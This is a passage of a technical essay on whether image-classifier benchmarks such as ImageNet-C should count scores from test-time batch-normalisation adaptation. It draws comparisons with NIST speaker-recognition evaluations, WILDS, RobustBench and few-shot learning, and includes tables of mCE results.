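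The theory implies that a batch should be useless under covariate shift, because the relation between picture and label is then the same in every environment and the right-hand condition fails. Yet ResNet-50 gains 11.5 percentage points on ImageNet-C with batches, and people usually treat ImageNet-C as covariate shift. This is probably because the theorem concerns an ideal classifier, which already captures how hazy pictures relate to labels, whereas ResNet-50 was trained only on clean ones. Müller and colleagues warn that an imperfect model can seem to benefit from a batch even where an ideal one would not.

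If that is right, adapting to a batch on ImageNet-C mostly makes up for something the network never learned. Fog is visible in a single picture, so a defender of single-input scores can fairly argue that a better network would not need the batch, and that a benchmark should reward people for building one.

An experiment by Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, supports the same conclusion. They trained a transformer to label each picture using earlier, unlabelled pictures from the same environment. On handwritten characters, where each environment was one writer, 25 earlier pictures raised accuracy by 8.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C, the same number raised it by only 0.9 points. A writer's other characters can clarify an ambiguous stroke, but knowing the corruption seems to help much less, at least for a network trained on a range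 of corruptions.

Researchers in domain generalisation tend to treat any use of the test pictures as a change of task. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists training on unlabelled samples from the test domain as a form of information leakage, along with choosing a model's settings after looking at test pictures. It classes such training as domain adaptation rather than forbidding it. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) also treats test-time adaptation as a separate setting from domain generalisation, in which the trained model is applied directly to unseen samples.

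However, people with real data often already know how it is grouped, as the hospital and the factory do. Gupta and colleagues quote the researcher Léon Bottou: "Nature does not shuffle data." An evaluator who withholds the grouping is also making a choice, and probably the wrong one for the hospital. Still, real images seldom arrive sorted as neatly as those in ImageNet-C, with 50,000 in a row at the same severity.

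### The 2020 reviews

The NeurIPS reviewers of Schneider and colleagues' 2020 paper argued about whether the method's gains would carry over to other data. The most critical of the four saw the method as a fix for a peculiarity of ImageNet-C. This reviewer pointed out that the gains had not appeared on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs, or on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The reviewer added that the corruptions in ImageNet-C were artificial and perhaps not typical of real ones.

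Schneider and colleagues replied with results on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where adaptation cut ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9%. They also explained why they did not expect the method to handle the more complex shifts in ObjectNet. In response, the critic raised their score from 4 to 6 ("marginally above the acceptance threshold"), but the reply did not settle how common such shifts are.

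The other three were friendlier:

- One went from 5 to 7. This reviewer had complained mainly about the writing and the theory, and thought the paper made a good case for letting models adapt during evaluation.
- Another praised the method for its efficient use of "previously unexploited information". That information is just what the grouping argument objects to.
- The third regretted that the tests covered a single dataset, and found the new results encouraging.

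The meta-reviewer recommended that NeurIPS accept Schneider and colleagues' paper, and asked them to add the new experiments.

The ImageNet-R results partly address the critic's objection. The pictures come in many styles, so adaptation can help even when a batch doesn't share one exact corruption. But the pictures had still been sorted in a sense, because someone collected renditions and left out ordinary photographs. The gain was also much smaller, at 3.9 points, and ResNet-50 needed more than 32 pictures to improve at all.

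### The first picture after a change

If a passing lorry throws mud over a car's camera, the car has to interpret the next frame with no other muddy frames to learn from, and a mistake then could matter more than a hundred later ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich present ImageNet-C as a guide to which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, so such cases are relevant to the benchmark's stated purpose. The problem is worse for rare events, because something that happens once a year never fills a batch.

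Average accuracy over long uniform streams almost completely hides errors made just after the corruption changes. When a model is tested on ImageNet-C one condition at a time, the corruption changes once every 50,000 images. Even if the model mislabelled all of the first 32 images after every change, its average accuracy would fall by at most 0.064 percentage points.

*Probabilistic Test-Time Generalization by Variational Neighbor-Labeling* (2023) proposes an adaptive method and notes that other adaptive methods usually need large batches of test inputs, which aren't always available in real applications.

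Gupta and colleagues measured how accurate models are before the batch arrives. They compared a plain network with two that use earlier pictures from the same environment: ARM, which summarises those pictures, and their own transformer, ICRM, which can access each one. They recorded average accuracy in new environments after different numbers of earlier pictures.

| Accuracy (%) by number of earlier pictures | 0 | 25 | 100 |
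|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, plain network | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Handwriting, ARM | 49.5 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
| Handwriting, ICRM | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Rotated digits, plain network | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Rotated digits, ARM | 36.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Rotated digits, ICRM | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |

(ARM is short for Adaptive Risk Minimization, and ICRM for In-Context Risk Minimization.)

On rotated digits, a benchmark that scored only the hundredth picture would rank ARM above the plain network. But ARM is 57.7 points worse on the first picture, and even at its later lead of 1.3 points, it would need about 44 more pictures to make up that deficit.

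ICRM shows that adaptive methods don't have to be much less accurate on the first picture. Its accuracy starts within a point of the plain network's on both tasks and then rises above it. Its training includes cases with no earlier pictures, and Gupta and colleagues prove that in those cases an ideal version would behave exactly like a plain network trained on all the environments together. BN adaptation can also be made safe with few pictures by keeping enough of the training statistics. Without them, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight pictures to beat the fixed ResNet-50. The best answer to the first-picture argument may be to report accuracy by the number of pictures seen, as the table above does.

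Fixed classifiers are also vulnerable to sudden changes, because one picture may not show that anything has changed. Müller and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that involved telling low digits from high ones on coloured backgrounds. The colour matched the correct answer 80% to 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the new environment.

| Accuracy (%) | Familiar environments | New environment |
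|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on colour | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Network that relies on shape | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching between them, based on a set of pictures | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Switching between them, based on one picture | 84.0 | 14.0 |

The system could recognise the new environment and switch to the safer network when it had a set of pictures, but with only one it mostly failed to do so and kept making the same mistake. A defender of fixed functions can point to the shape network, which gets 73.1% right from the first picture onwards, but using it means losing about 11 points of accuracy in familiar conditions. Whether that is worth it depends on how often conditions change and how much harm the first few errors do.

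### The same information for every entrant

Training a ResNet-50 partly on pictures repainted in different styles improves its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 without adaptation, and from 62.2 to 59.5 with full adaptation. But if one column listed the plain model's score with adaptation (62.2) and the specially trained model's score without it (69.3), the training would appear to do harm.

Researchers in domain generalisation worry about far smaller advantages. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that a test is accurate only if information about the test data is unavailable. One leak they studied is choosing a model's settings by its performance on the test domain, which raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.5% in one experiment. They also objected to pretraining on labelled ImageNet pictures, which can resemble the test pictures.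 The ranking of algorithms changed under their stricter rules. Neither leak involves batches, but researchers who rewrite a protocol over leaks of this size are unlikely to accept an 11.5-point gain from unlabelled test pictures unless it is disclosed.

Some researchers have designed methods around the same rule. *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (2023) corrects the feature statistics of each test image separately, on the grounds that the test set is unavailable in domain generalisation.

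RobustBench is a benchmark that does write the single-input format into its rules. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set it up mainly to measure adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on pictures that an attacker has altered slightly in order to cause errors. They define an entrant as a function from one picture to a list of class scores, and they impose three restrictions:

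- The scores must respond to small changes in the picture, so that the classifier has non-zero gradients.
- The classifier must not use randomness when it predicts.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when it predicts.

Croce and colleagues say their restrictions are meant to make testing against attacks reliable, and they raise no objection to batches. Many standard attacks use the classifier's gradients to find the most damaging alteration. An optimisation loop makes those gradients very hard or computationally demanding to obtain, so an attack can fail even though the classifier is no more robust. Croce and colleagues had seen published figures greatly overstate robustness. One defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% dropped to 18.5% under their standard set of attacks, and to 7.4% when they ran one of those attacks with more restarts. They accept that the restrictions may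 bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them once reliable tests exist. They list a standardised evaluation of test-time adaptation as a possible next step.

RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions, where there is no attacker and the evaluator averages accuracy. The reason for the restrictions doesn't apply there, but the same entry rules do. Their effect on adaptive methods is rather haphazard. Tent and MEMO both break the rule against optimisation loops, although MEMO needs only one picture. BN adaptation has no such loop, so only the definition of an entrant excludes its batch version, and its single-picture version appears to satisfy every rule. RobustBench is therefore good evidence that a single-input format is practical, but not that adapting to a batch is unfair.

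Equal information doesn't require single inputs in any case, because an evaluator could give every entrant the same batch. And the single-input rule has never made information equal. Hendrycks and Dietterich let entrants add whatever other training sets they like. Schneider and colleagues report how much that freedom is worth for one large network, a ResNeXt-101:

| ResNeXt-101 (same architecture throughout) | mCE |
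|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, fixed | 66.6 |
| Trained on ImageNet, adapted to test pictures | 56.7 |
| Pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, fixed | 51.7 |

The extra training pictures, which the rules allow, improved the score by 14.9 points, compared with 9.9 for the unlabelled test pictures, which the rules don't allow. Presumably many of the Instagram pictures were blurred, dark or heavily compressed. If the objection is that some models get more information than others, it applies to training data at least as much as to batches. The remedy would be for entrants to declare what they used and for evaluators to compare models that had similar information.

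## The case for separate tracks, and how evaluations have run them

A factory owner whose camera has a greasy lens needs to know how accurate a classifier is after it has adapted to the haze, while a phone user with one rainy photograph needs to know how accurate it is before any adaptation. An evaluator can publish the two results in separate tables, or tracks, rank entries only within their own track, and fix in advance what data the adaptive entries may use.

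Schneider and colleagues want every ImageNet-C report to include adapted scores, whereas separate tracks make adapting optional. A researcher with a new training method can enter only the fixed track, without choosing a batch size. The adaptive track compares adaptation methods on the same inputs in the same order. The organiser can still require adaptive entrants to submit the same system with adaptation switched off, to show how much of the score came from adapting.

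It makes sense to divide the tracks by whether a method uses test inputs other than the one it is making a prediction for. A method such as MEMO, which adapts to one image and then resets, would belong in the fixed track.

An optional track may attract no entrants, and an empty leaderboard can't influence research. Speech researchers tried an optional track between 2004 and 2008.

### The speaker recognition evaluations

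The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested speaker recognition systems since 1996. In each trial, the system must decide whether a particular person, the target, is speaking in a recording. It first receives some of the target's speech, which in 2005 ranged from ten seconds to eight telephone conversations, and builds a model of the voice. It then receives the test recording and answers yes or no, with a confidence score.

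Until 2004, NIST allowed no adaptation. A system had to judge each recording with a fixed model and without using any other test recording. NIST (2005) explained in a footnote to its evaluation plan that it regarded the technology as "application-ready", so a system had to handle whatever recording came next "without the (artificial) knowledge of other test data". NIST made this case for single-input scores fifteen years before the argument over ImageNet-C. The same plan barred entrants from normalising over several test recordings, which is close to what BN adaptation does with a batch of images.

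There were still practical reasons to want adaptation. Hansen, Slyh and Anderson (2006) point out in *Supervised and Unsupervised Speaker Adaptation in the NIST 2005 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that telephone banking customers dislike giving long voice samples, and that voices change with age. A system that learns from the calls it receives could deal with both problems. So NIST (2004) kept its ban for the basic tests and added an optional "unsupervised adaptation mode" to each of that year's 28 tests.

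The 2005 plan sets out the mode in most detail:

1. NIST grouped the trials by target and put each target's test recordings in date order. Systems had to take them in that order.
2. After each trial, a system could update its model of the target, and its background model of other speakers, with the test recordings it had processed so far for that target. The current recording counted.
3. Nobody told the system whether its earlier answers were right.
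4. When the next target came up, the system had to discard everything it had learned and return to its original state.
5. Entrants had to submit results for the same test without adaptation.

NIST (2006) kept these rules for 15 tests. NIST (2008) offered unsupervised adaptation in 13 and added a rule that a system could not reprocess earlier trials, so an entrant could not revise a doubtful answer after hearing later recordings. Every line in a results file carried a letter, "n" for no adaptation or "u" for unsupervised, and all entrants had to complete the core test without adaptation.

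These rules address several objections to adapted scores on ImageNet-C. A system couldn't use the fiftieth recording to answer the first, as a classifier can under full adaptation. The resets also meant that a system's score reflected how slowly it adapted at the start. Hansen and colleagues' tables for 2005 show 31,315 trials for 635 targets in the test with one training conversation, so a system started afresh about every 49 trials, compared with every 50,000 pictures on ImageNet-C.

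NIST did help the systems by always indicating when the target had changed, whereas a camera system in use receives no signal when mud hits the lens. NIST also supplied the target's sex, the language, and whether a recording came over a telephone line, but not the caller's handset type. A system could use the handset type only if it detected it automatically.

### What the adaptive entrants gained

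Adaptation helped very little in the first year. In *Speaker adaptation in the NIST speaker recognition evaluation 2004*, van Leeuwen (2005) reports promising results on development data but hardly any benefit in the evaluation. Hansen and colleagues suggest this may be because van Leeuwen had tuned some settings on recordings from 2002, which were all in English and from mobile phones, while the 2004 recordings also included landlines and other languages. Przybocki, Martin and Le, who ran the evaluations, called the 2004 results "unimpressive" in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* and noted that one site had promising results in 2005.

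Published experiments on NIST's data look better. Most of them report the minimum of NIST's detection cost, which combines two kinds of error: a miss (rejecting the target) and a false alarm (accepting somebody else). Up to 2008, the normalised cost worked out as

$$C=\frac{10\times0.01\times P_{\text{miss}}+1\times0.99\times P_{\text{FA}}}{0.1}=P_{\text{miss}}+9.9\,P_{\text{FA}}$$

NIST weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm and assumed that the target speaks in 1% of trials. A perfect system has a cost of 0, and one that rejects everybody has a cost of 1. The "minimum" cost is the cost at the best threshold, chosen afterwards using the correct answers.

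| Experiment | Speech for training each target's model | Minimum cost, fixed | Minimum cost, adapted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barras and colleagues, 2002 data | not stated | 0.33 | 0.25 | 24% |
| van Leeuwen, 2004 data | 8 conversations | 0.259 | 0.231 | 11% |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2005 data | 10 seconds | 0.708 | 0.590 | 17% |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2005 data | 1 conversation | 0.385 | 0.302 | 22% |
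| Hansen and colleagues, 2005 data | 8 conversations | 0.264 | 0.210 | 20% |
| Vair and colleagues, 2006 data | 1 conversation | 0.236 | 0.202 | 14% |
| Dalmasso and colleagues, 2008 data | 10 seconds | 0.731 | 0.724 | 1% |

The first row comes from *Unsupervised Online Adaptation for Speaker Verification over the Telephone* (Barras, Meignier and Gauvain, 2004). NIST had no adaptation mode in 2002, so the researchers arranged that year's recordings into a suitable order themselves. The last two rows come from one team at the speech company Loquendo and the Politecnico di Torino, in *Loquendo* (Vair, Colibro and colleagues, 2007) and *Loquendo* (Dalmasso, Castaldo and colleagues, 2009). In 2008 the team tried adaptation on the test it considered hardest, with ten seconds of speech for training and ten for testing, which probably explains much of the drop from 14% to 1%. Van Leeuwen's gain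 came from a later analysis of the evaluation data. People also tend to publish experiments that work, so the table may well overstate the benefit of adaptation.

The main danger was updating the target's model with someone else's recording. Hansen and colleagues updated the model whenever a recording scored above a threshold, and counted how often the recording came from someone else. The last two columns give the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate.

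| Training speech | Updates that used somebody else's voice | Target's recordings not used | Equal error rate, fixed | Equal error rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15% | 51% | 20.75% | 26.66% |
| 1 conversation | 7% | 26% | 10.73% | 10.51% |
| 8 conversations | 3% | 20% | 7.32% | 5.84% |

With ten seconds of training speech, adaptation reduced the minimum cost by 17% but raised the equal error rate by almost six percentage points. The results differ because NIST's cost depends mostly on performance when false alarms are rare, and adaptation improved performance only in that range. If an adaptive track had used equal error rate as its headline measure, adaptation would have appeared harmful in this case.

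When Hansen and colleagues told the same system which recordings were the target's, so that it updated only on those, the equal error rate fell to 13.38%. The recordings therefore held plenty of useful information, but a weak system couldn't identify the right ones. Van Leeuwen similarly concluded from 2004 that adaptation needs a system that already performs reasonably well and has well-calibrated confidence scores. Vair and colleagues took a more cautious approach, using the unadapted system to choose the recordings, with a strict threshold. It found 72% of the target's recordings, and only 5% of those it chose belonged to somebody else.

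The order of the trials mattered as well. *Unsupervised model adaptation for speaker verification* (Preti and Bonastre, 2006) used the 2005 data to compare updating after each recording with a batch mode, in which the system adapted to a whole set of recordings before scoring any of them. The batch mode worked clearly better, and the paper describes adapting one recording at a time as intrinsically difficult. But NIST's rules allowed only adapting one recording at a time, because an answer could not draw on later recordings.

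These gains don't predict how much adaptation helps on corrupted images, because a speaker recognition system gets extra examples of the voice it has to recognise, while BN adaptation only corrects for a nuisance such as haze. The design of the mode does carry over to image benchmarks.

### Why NIST dropped the mode

NIST dropped the adaptation mode in the next evaluation after 2008, citing a changed performance measure and limited participation in past evaluations (NIST, 2010).

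Martin and Greenberg (2008), in *2008 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, counted 107 systems from 46 sites or collaborations, a record turnout, but only six of the systems used unsupervised adaptation. Two years earlier, Przybocki and colleagues had hoped that more sites would try it. NIST had encouraged adaptation by not counting adapted results towards the limit of three systems per site. But entrants who used adaptation had to run every test twice, process the trials in strict order and describe their method, with no guarantee of better results.

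As for the measure, NIST changed the costs for the core test in 2010. A miss and a false alarm now cost the same, and the assumed frequency of the target fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The normalised cost became

$$C=\frac{1\times0.001\times P_{\text{miss}}+1\times0.999\times P_{\text{FA}}}{0.001}=P_{\text{miss}}+999\,P_{\text{FA}}$$

so a false alarm weighed about a hundred times as much as before.

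NIST didn't explain why this counted against adaptation, but I can infer a possible reason from the arithmetic.

In the 2005 test with one training conversation, the target was speaking in 8.9% of the trials, or roughly four of each target's 49. If the rate had been 1 in 1,000, only about one target in twenty would have had any test recordings of their own for a system to learn from, and the system could have learned from the wrong person on all the other recordings. Targets spoke far more often in NIST's test data than in the application that the new costs described, so an adapted score would have been hard to interpret. The same problem arises on ImageNet-C if real batches are less uniform than the benchmark's.

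NIST's experience partly supports separate tracks. The rules worked for four evaluations, and the compulsory unadapted results made each gain from adaptation easy to see. But so few entrants chose to adapt that NIST dropped the option, which is a good argument for including adapted scores in every report, as Schneider and colleagues want. An image track might attract more entrants, since BN adaptation is so easy to add.

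### Adapting to a separate set

Image benchmarks have mostly used their submission rules to separate models that adapt to test batches from models that don't. MillionTrees, a benchmark for finding trees in aerial images, bars models from using batch statistics during evaluation, "to avoid unintended adaptation". A programmer can adapt a network by accident by forgetting to switch its batch normalisation layers out of training mode. MillionTrees lists non-standard entries separately, so a researcher who adapts on purpose can still take part.

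Its organisers modelled it on WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WILDS 2.0, which adds unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets. Some of this data comes from the test domains, but it is separate from the examples used for scoring. Entrants say which unlabelled data they used.

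This is the factory that collects pictures on Monday and scores Tuesday's one by one. It removes several objections at once:

- The entrant submits an ordinary function of one picture.
- Every entrant can have the same unlabelled data, and the organiser can fix how much.
- The system can answer the first scored picture as well as the thousandth.
- Methods that need hours of training can compete, because nobody is waiting for an answer.

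A separate set doesn't answer the other objections. Somebody still has to know which hospital or camera the pictures will come from and collect some in advance, which the driver with mud on the camera can't do. The entrant also still submits a model fitted to one domain. And a separate set can't be used to measure how quickly a system recovers after a change, though quick recovery is the main purpose of an online method.

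Extra unlabelled data don't guarantee a gain either. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested a range of methods that learn from such data and found that they had limited success on WILDS.

### The few-shot precedent

Researchers in few-shot learning were running two tracks before they realized it. A few-shot model receives a few labelled pictures from classes it has never seen, often one or five from each of five classes, and then has to label new pictures from those classes. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that published results for the well-known method MAML used BN layers that computed their statistics over all the test pictures together. They tested their own method, Reptile, with and without this pooling on a small version of ImageNet.

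| Accuracy, five classes | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, test pictures normalised together | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Reptile, each test picture alone | 47.1% | 62.7% |
| Reptile, test pictures normalised together | 50.0% | 66.0% |

Comparing the first two rows puts MAML ahead, but Reptile leads when both methods have the same information. The order reverses because of a setting in the normalisation layers that many papers would not have mentioned.

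Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020) objected in *TaskNorm* that such results depend on how the test set is composed, and may not hold if the pictures arrive one at a time or one class at a time. Their alternative computes its statistics from the labelled examples and the single picture under test, so no information passes between test pictures.

Later methods used the test set more deliberately, and many benefited from its equal class sizes. A typical few-shot test has 75 pictures, 15 from each of five classes. A method that assumes equal classes can work partly by elimination, because once it has confidently labelled 15 pictures as terriers, a doubtful sixteenth is probably something else. When Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, drew the class proportions at random instead, accuracy fell substantially for several leading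 methods, in some cases below that of methods that label each picture alone.

So a separate track is not enough if its test stream has a convenient pattern that users' data won't have. ImageNet-C is balanced in the same way, with 50 images from each of the 1,000 classes in every condition.

### What an adaptive entry should declare

An adapted score is hard to use unless the reader knows what data the system had access to and when. NIST's plans cover most of these details, and the right-hand column below gives them for Schneider and colleagues' partial adaptation of ResNet-50.

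| Item | NIST's speaker recognition rules | ResNet-50, partial adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled inputs used | Test recordings for the same target, up to the current one | The 8 pictures in the batch, which are also the ones scored |
| Order and grouping | By target, then by date | One corruption at one severity, with classes shuffled |
| What the system is told | When the target changes; sex; language | Nothing, but the batches come ready sorted |
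| When answers become final | After each trial, with no reprocessing (2008) | After each batch of 8 |
| What the system keeps | Updates for the current target only | Nothing from one batch to the next |
| Data for choosing settings | Earlier evaluations, plus any others the entrant describes | The four hold-out corruptions |
| Score without adaptation | Compulsory | mCE 76.7, against 65.0 adapted |
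| Extra computing time | Entrants report it where relevant | Not part of the proposed score |

Entrants should also declare their pretraining data and give accuracy by the number of inputs seen since the last change.

An entrant's declaration is reliable only if the entrant keeps to it. NIST sent entrants the whole 2005 test set on DVD and trusted them to process the trials in order. An organiser who runs the entrants' code could enforce the order by releasing the inputs one batch at a time and recording the answers to each batch before releasing the next.

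## How much scores and rankings change

In 2020, researchers who wanted a better ImageNet-C score from a ResNet-50 mostly changed its training. Schneider and colleagues took the finished networks, applied BN adaptation, and scored them again. They covered these training methods:

- Stylized ImageNet (SIN) repaints the training pictures in the styles of paintings.
- Adversarial noise training (ANT) adds noise from a second network, which learns to make the noise as harmful as possible.
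- AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each picture.
- DeepAugment runs pictures through image-processing networks with randomly distorted weights.
- Assemble Net combines several changes to the architecture and the training.

| ResNet-50, by training | mCE, fixed | mCE, batches of 8 | mCE, full | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 39.2% | 50.7% |
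| SIN | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 50.4% | 58.0% |
| ANT+SIN | 60.7 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 52.6% | 58.0% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| DeepAugment+AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Assemble Net | 52.3 | – | 50.1 | 59.2% | 60.8% |

All eight models improve, but the plain network lowers its mCE by 14.5 points and Assemble Net by only 2.2 (the paper prints 1.2, apparently a subtraction error). A worse starting score doesn't guarantee a bigger improvement, since AugMix starts ahead of SIN and still improves more.

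The "full" scores use no training statistics (N = 0). Every network except the plain one used smaller batches, which should make little difference, because the plain network already reaches 62.4 with batches of 512 and almost no weight on the training statistics. For batches of 8, Schneider and colleagues tried every power of two from 1 to 1,024 as N and kept the one with the lowest mCE on the four hold-out corruptions. The N they kept sometimes gave a slightly higher mCE on the test corruptions than another N would have. The 48.4 for DeepAugment+AugMix matches their result for N = 64, while N = 32 would have given 47.8.

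Adaptation reduced the plain network's error on all 15 corruptions. The average error fell by 14.9 percentage points on noise, 12.8 on the digital corruptions, 10.0 on weather and 9.2 on blur. The drop was smallest on blur, perhaps because blur removes fine detail that new means and variances can't restore.

### Other networks and other teams

Schneider and colleagues also adapted 25 ordinary ImageNet networks from the torchvision software library, using batches of 2,000. Every architecture family improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE.

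Benz and colleagues tested six networks from the same library with much less data. They computed the batch normalization statistics only once per condition, from 32 images.

| Network | mCE, fixed | mCE, statistics from 32 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 66.4 | 57.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.7 | 58.2 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| VGG-19 | 81.6 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 73.7 |

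Their 64.9 for ResNet-50 is very close to the 64.5 that Schneider and colleagues got by computing fresh statistics for every batch of 32 (with N = 1). Nado and colleagues reported an mCE of 60.28 on ImageNet-C with batches of 100, which they believed was the best result without extra data augmentation or changes to training. So three teams found large gains, and the size of the gain for a plain ResNet-50 is well established.

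Adaptation also leaves the ranking of the six networks unchanged, so somebody choosing among them would make the same choice from either column.

### How many pictures it takes

The gain depends on batch size, and some networks need larger batches than others. The scores below, also from Schneider and colleagues, all use N = 32, so only the batch size changes.

| Pictures per batch | Plain | AugMix | ANT+SIN |
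|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 76.7 | 65.3 | 60.7 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 61.8 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 67.7 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| 8 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 54.6 |
| 16 | 63.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 |
| 32 | 62.7 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| 128 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| 512 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 53.5 |

The plain network gets almost all of its gain by 32 pictures. ANT+SIN also stops improving at around 32, while AugMix gains another 1.7 points between 32 and 512.

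AugMix overtakes ANT+SIN at a batch size between 8 and 16 pictures. In the main results for batches of 8, the two networks are practically tied at 55.4 and 55.3, partly because tuning on the hold-out corruptions evidently gave N = 64 for ANT+SIN and N = 32 for AugMix. With N = 32 for both, ANT+SIN is still 0.8 points ahead.

In Schneider and colleagues' results, AugMix needs 32 pictures to beat the unadapted Assemble Net, which scores 52.3 (lower is better), and then only with a suitable N. With eight pictures, AugMix scores 55.4. Their abstract correctly gives 32, but elsewhere they write that eight are enough.

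### Which networks change places

| Moves ahead after adapting | Falls behind | mCE, both fixed | mCE, both adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ANT+SIN | 65.3 against 60.7 | 51.0 against 53.6 |
| AugMix | ANT | 65.3 against 63.4 | 51.0 against 53.6 |
| DeepAugment+AugMix | Assemble Net | 53.6 against 52.3 | 45.4 against 50.1 |
| DeepAugment | Assemble Net | 60.4 against 52.3 | 49.4 against 50.1 |

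The eight ResNet-50s in the first table make 28 pairs. Full adaptation reverses the four pairs above, leaves ANT and ANT+SIN tied, and keeps the other 23 in order. The overall change is modest, but DeepAugment+AugMix replaces Assemble Net in first place. Assemble Net drops to third, 4.7 points behind.

Adding SIN to ANT improves the fixed network's score by 2.7 points but leaves the adapted network's score unchanged. Someone designing a training method who looked only at fixed scores would conclude that the stylised pictures were worth adding, but they apparently aren't for a system that adapts to large uniform batches.

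AugMix may gain so much more than ANT because it doesn't train on noise. Schneider and colleagues compared the BN statistics for different corruptions and found that the three kinds of noise shift them in similar ways. A network trained with ANT, which uses noise, may therefore already store statistics that partly suit all three, leaving less for adaptation to correct. A network trained with AugMix may have good features but the wrong stored statistics.

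A larger reversal appears in the paper's appendix, where Schneider and colleagues adapted three SimCLRv2 networks with batches of 4,096 images and compared them with ordinary ResNets of the same depth. SimCLRv2 networks first learn from images without labels, and these three then trained on all the ImageNet labels.

| Depth | Ordinary, fixed | SimCLRv2, fixed | Ordinary, adapted | SimCLRv2, adapted |
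|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 62.2 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 66.6 | 59.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 | 64.2 |

SimCLRv2 is ahead at every depth when the networks are fixed and behind when they adapt. Adaptation even makes the largest SimCLRv2 network slightly worse. Converting these networks between software libraries lowered the accuracy of each on clean pictures by 0.7 points, which is too little to explain a swing of 8 to 12 points of mCE. The cause is unclear, but the result shows that the way a network learns can determine whether BN adaptation helps much.

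### Leaderboards that mix the columns

Ranking models by their adapted scores instead of their fixed scores changes a few positions. Mixing the two kinds of score in one list distorts the ranking more, because it compares adapted networks with fixed ones. With full adaptation, the plain ResNet-50 (62.2) beats the fixed versions of SIN, AugMix and ANT, three networks trained specially for robustness, but it ranks last when all four adapt.

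*Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, an undated online leaderboard, makes this mistake. It ranks 57 entries by mCE in a single list, and at least 16 of them use adaptation. The adapted plain ResNet-50 is three places above the fixed AugMix. The leaderboard has a column for augmentations but none for adaptation, so readers have to work out which entries adapt from their names. This is easy for "BatchNorm Adaptation, 8 samples" but harder for "ResNet50 + RPL". RPL stands for robust pseudo-labelling, in which the network trains on its own predictions for the test pictures. That entry scores 50.5, just ahead of a fixed ResNet-50 at 51.3 that combines two kinds of data augmentation. A reader who doesn't know the abbreviation could easily mistake RPL for a slightly better way of training.

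HyperAI's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C* lists several of the same adapted entries under a separate heading, so readers can at least see what kind of result they are. Adding one column to the mixed leaderboard, with the number of test images each entry adapted to and its score without adaptation, could fix most of the problem.

### Group normalisation and Fixup

BN adaptation works only on networks with BN layers, so a column of adapted scores might seem to favour one type of architecture. Schneider and colleagues trained networks at three depths with two alternatives to BN, group normalisation and Fixup. Group normalisation normalises each picture separately, while Fixup scales the initial weights carefully so that the network needs no normalisation layers.

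| mCE | BN, fixed | Group normalisation | Fixup | BN, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

On fixed scores, BN networks rank last at every depth, though only narrowly at 101 layers. With adaptation, they rank first by 7 to 10 points. Neither comparison is neutral. Without adaptation, BN networks have to use statistics that don't fit the corrupted images, even when better ones are easy to get. If BN adaptation is the only method available, only BN networks can use the batch.

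But the proposed rule lets a model use the whole batch in any way, and BN adaptation was just the easy way in 2020. Schneider and colleagues suspected that networks without BN have the same internal shift, hidden in their ordinary parameters, where it is harder to correct. If so, better adaptation methods should be able to help those networks too, and later results suggest that they can.

### Why severity-5 scores look different

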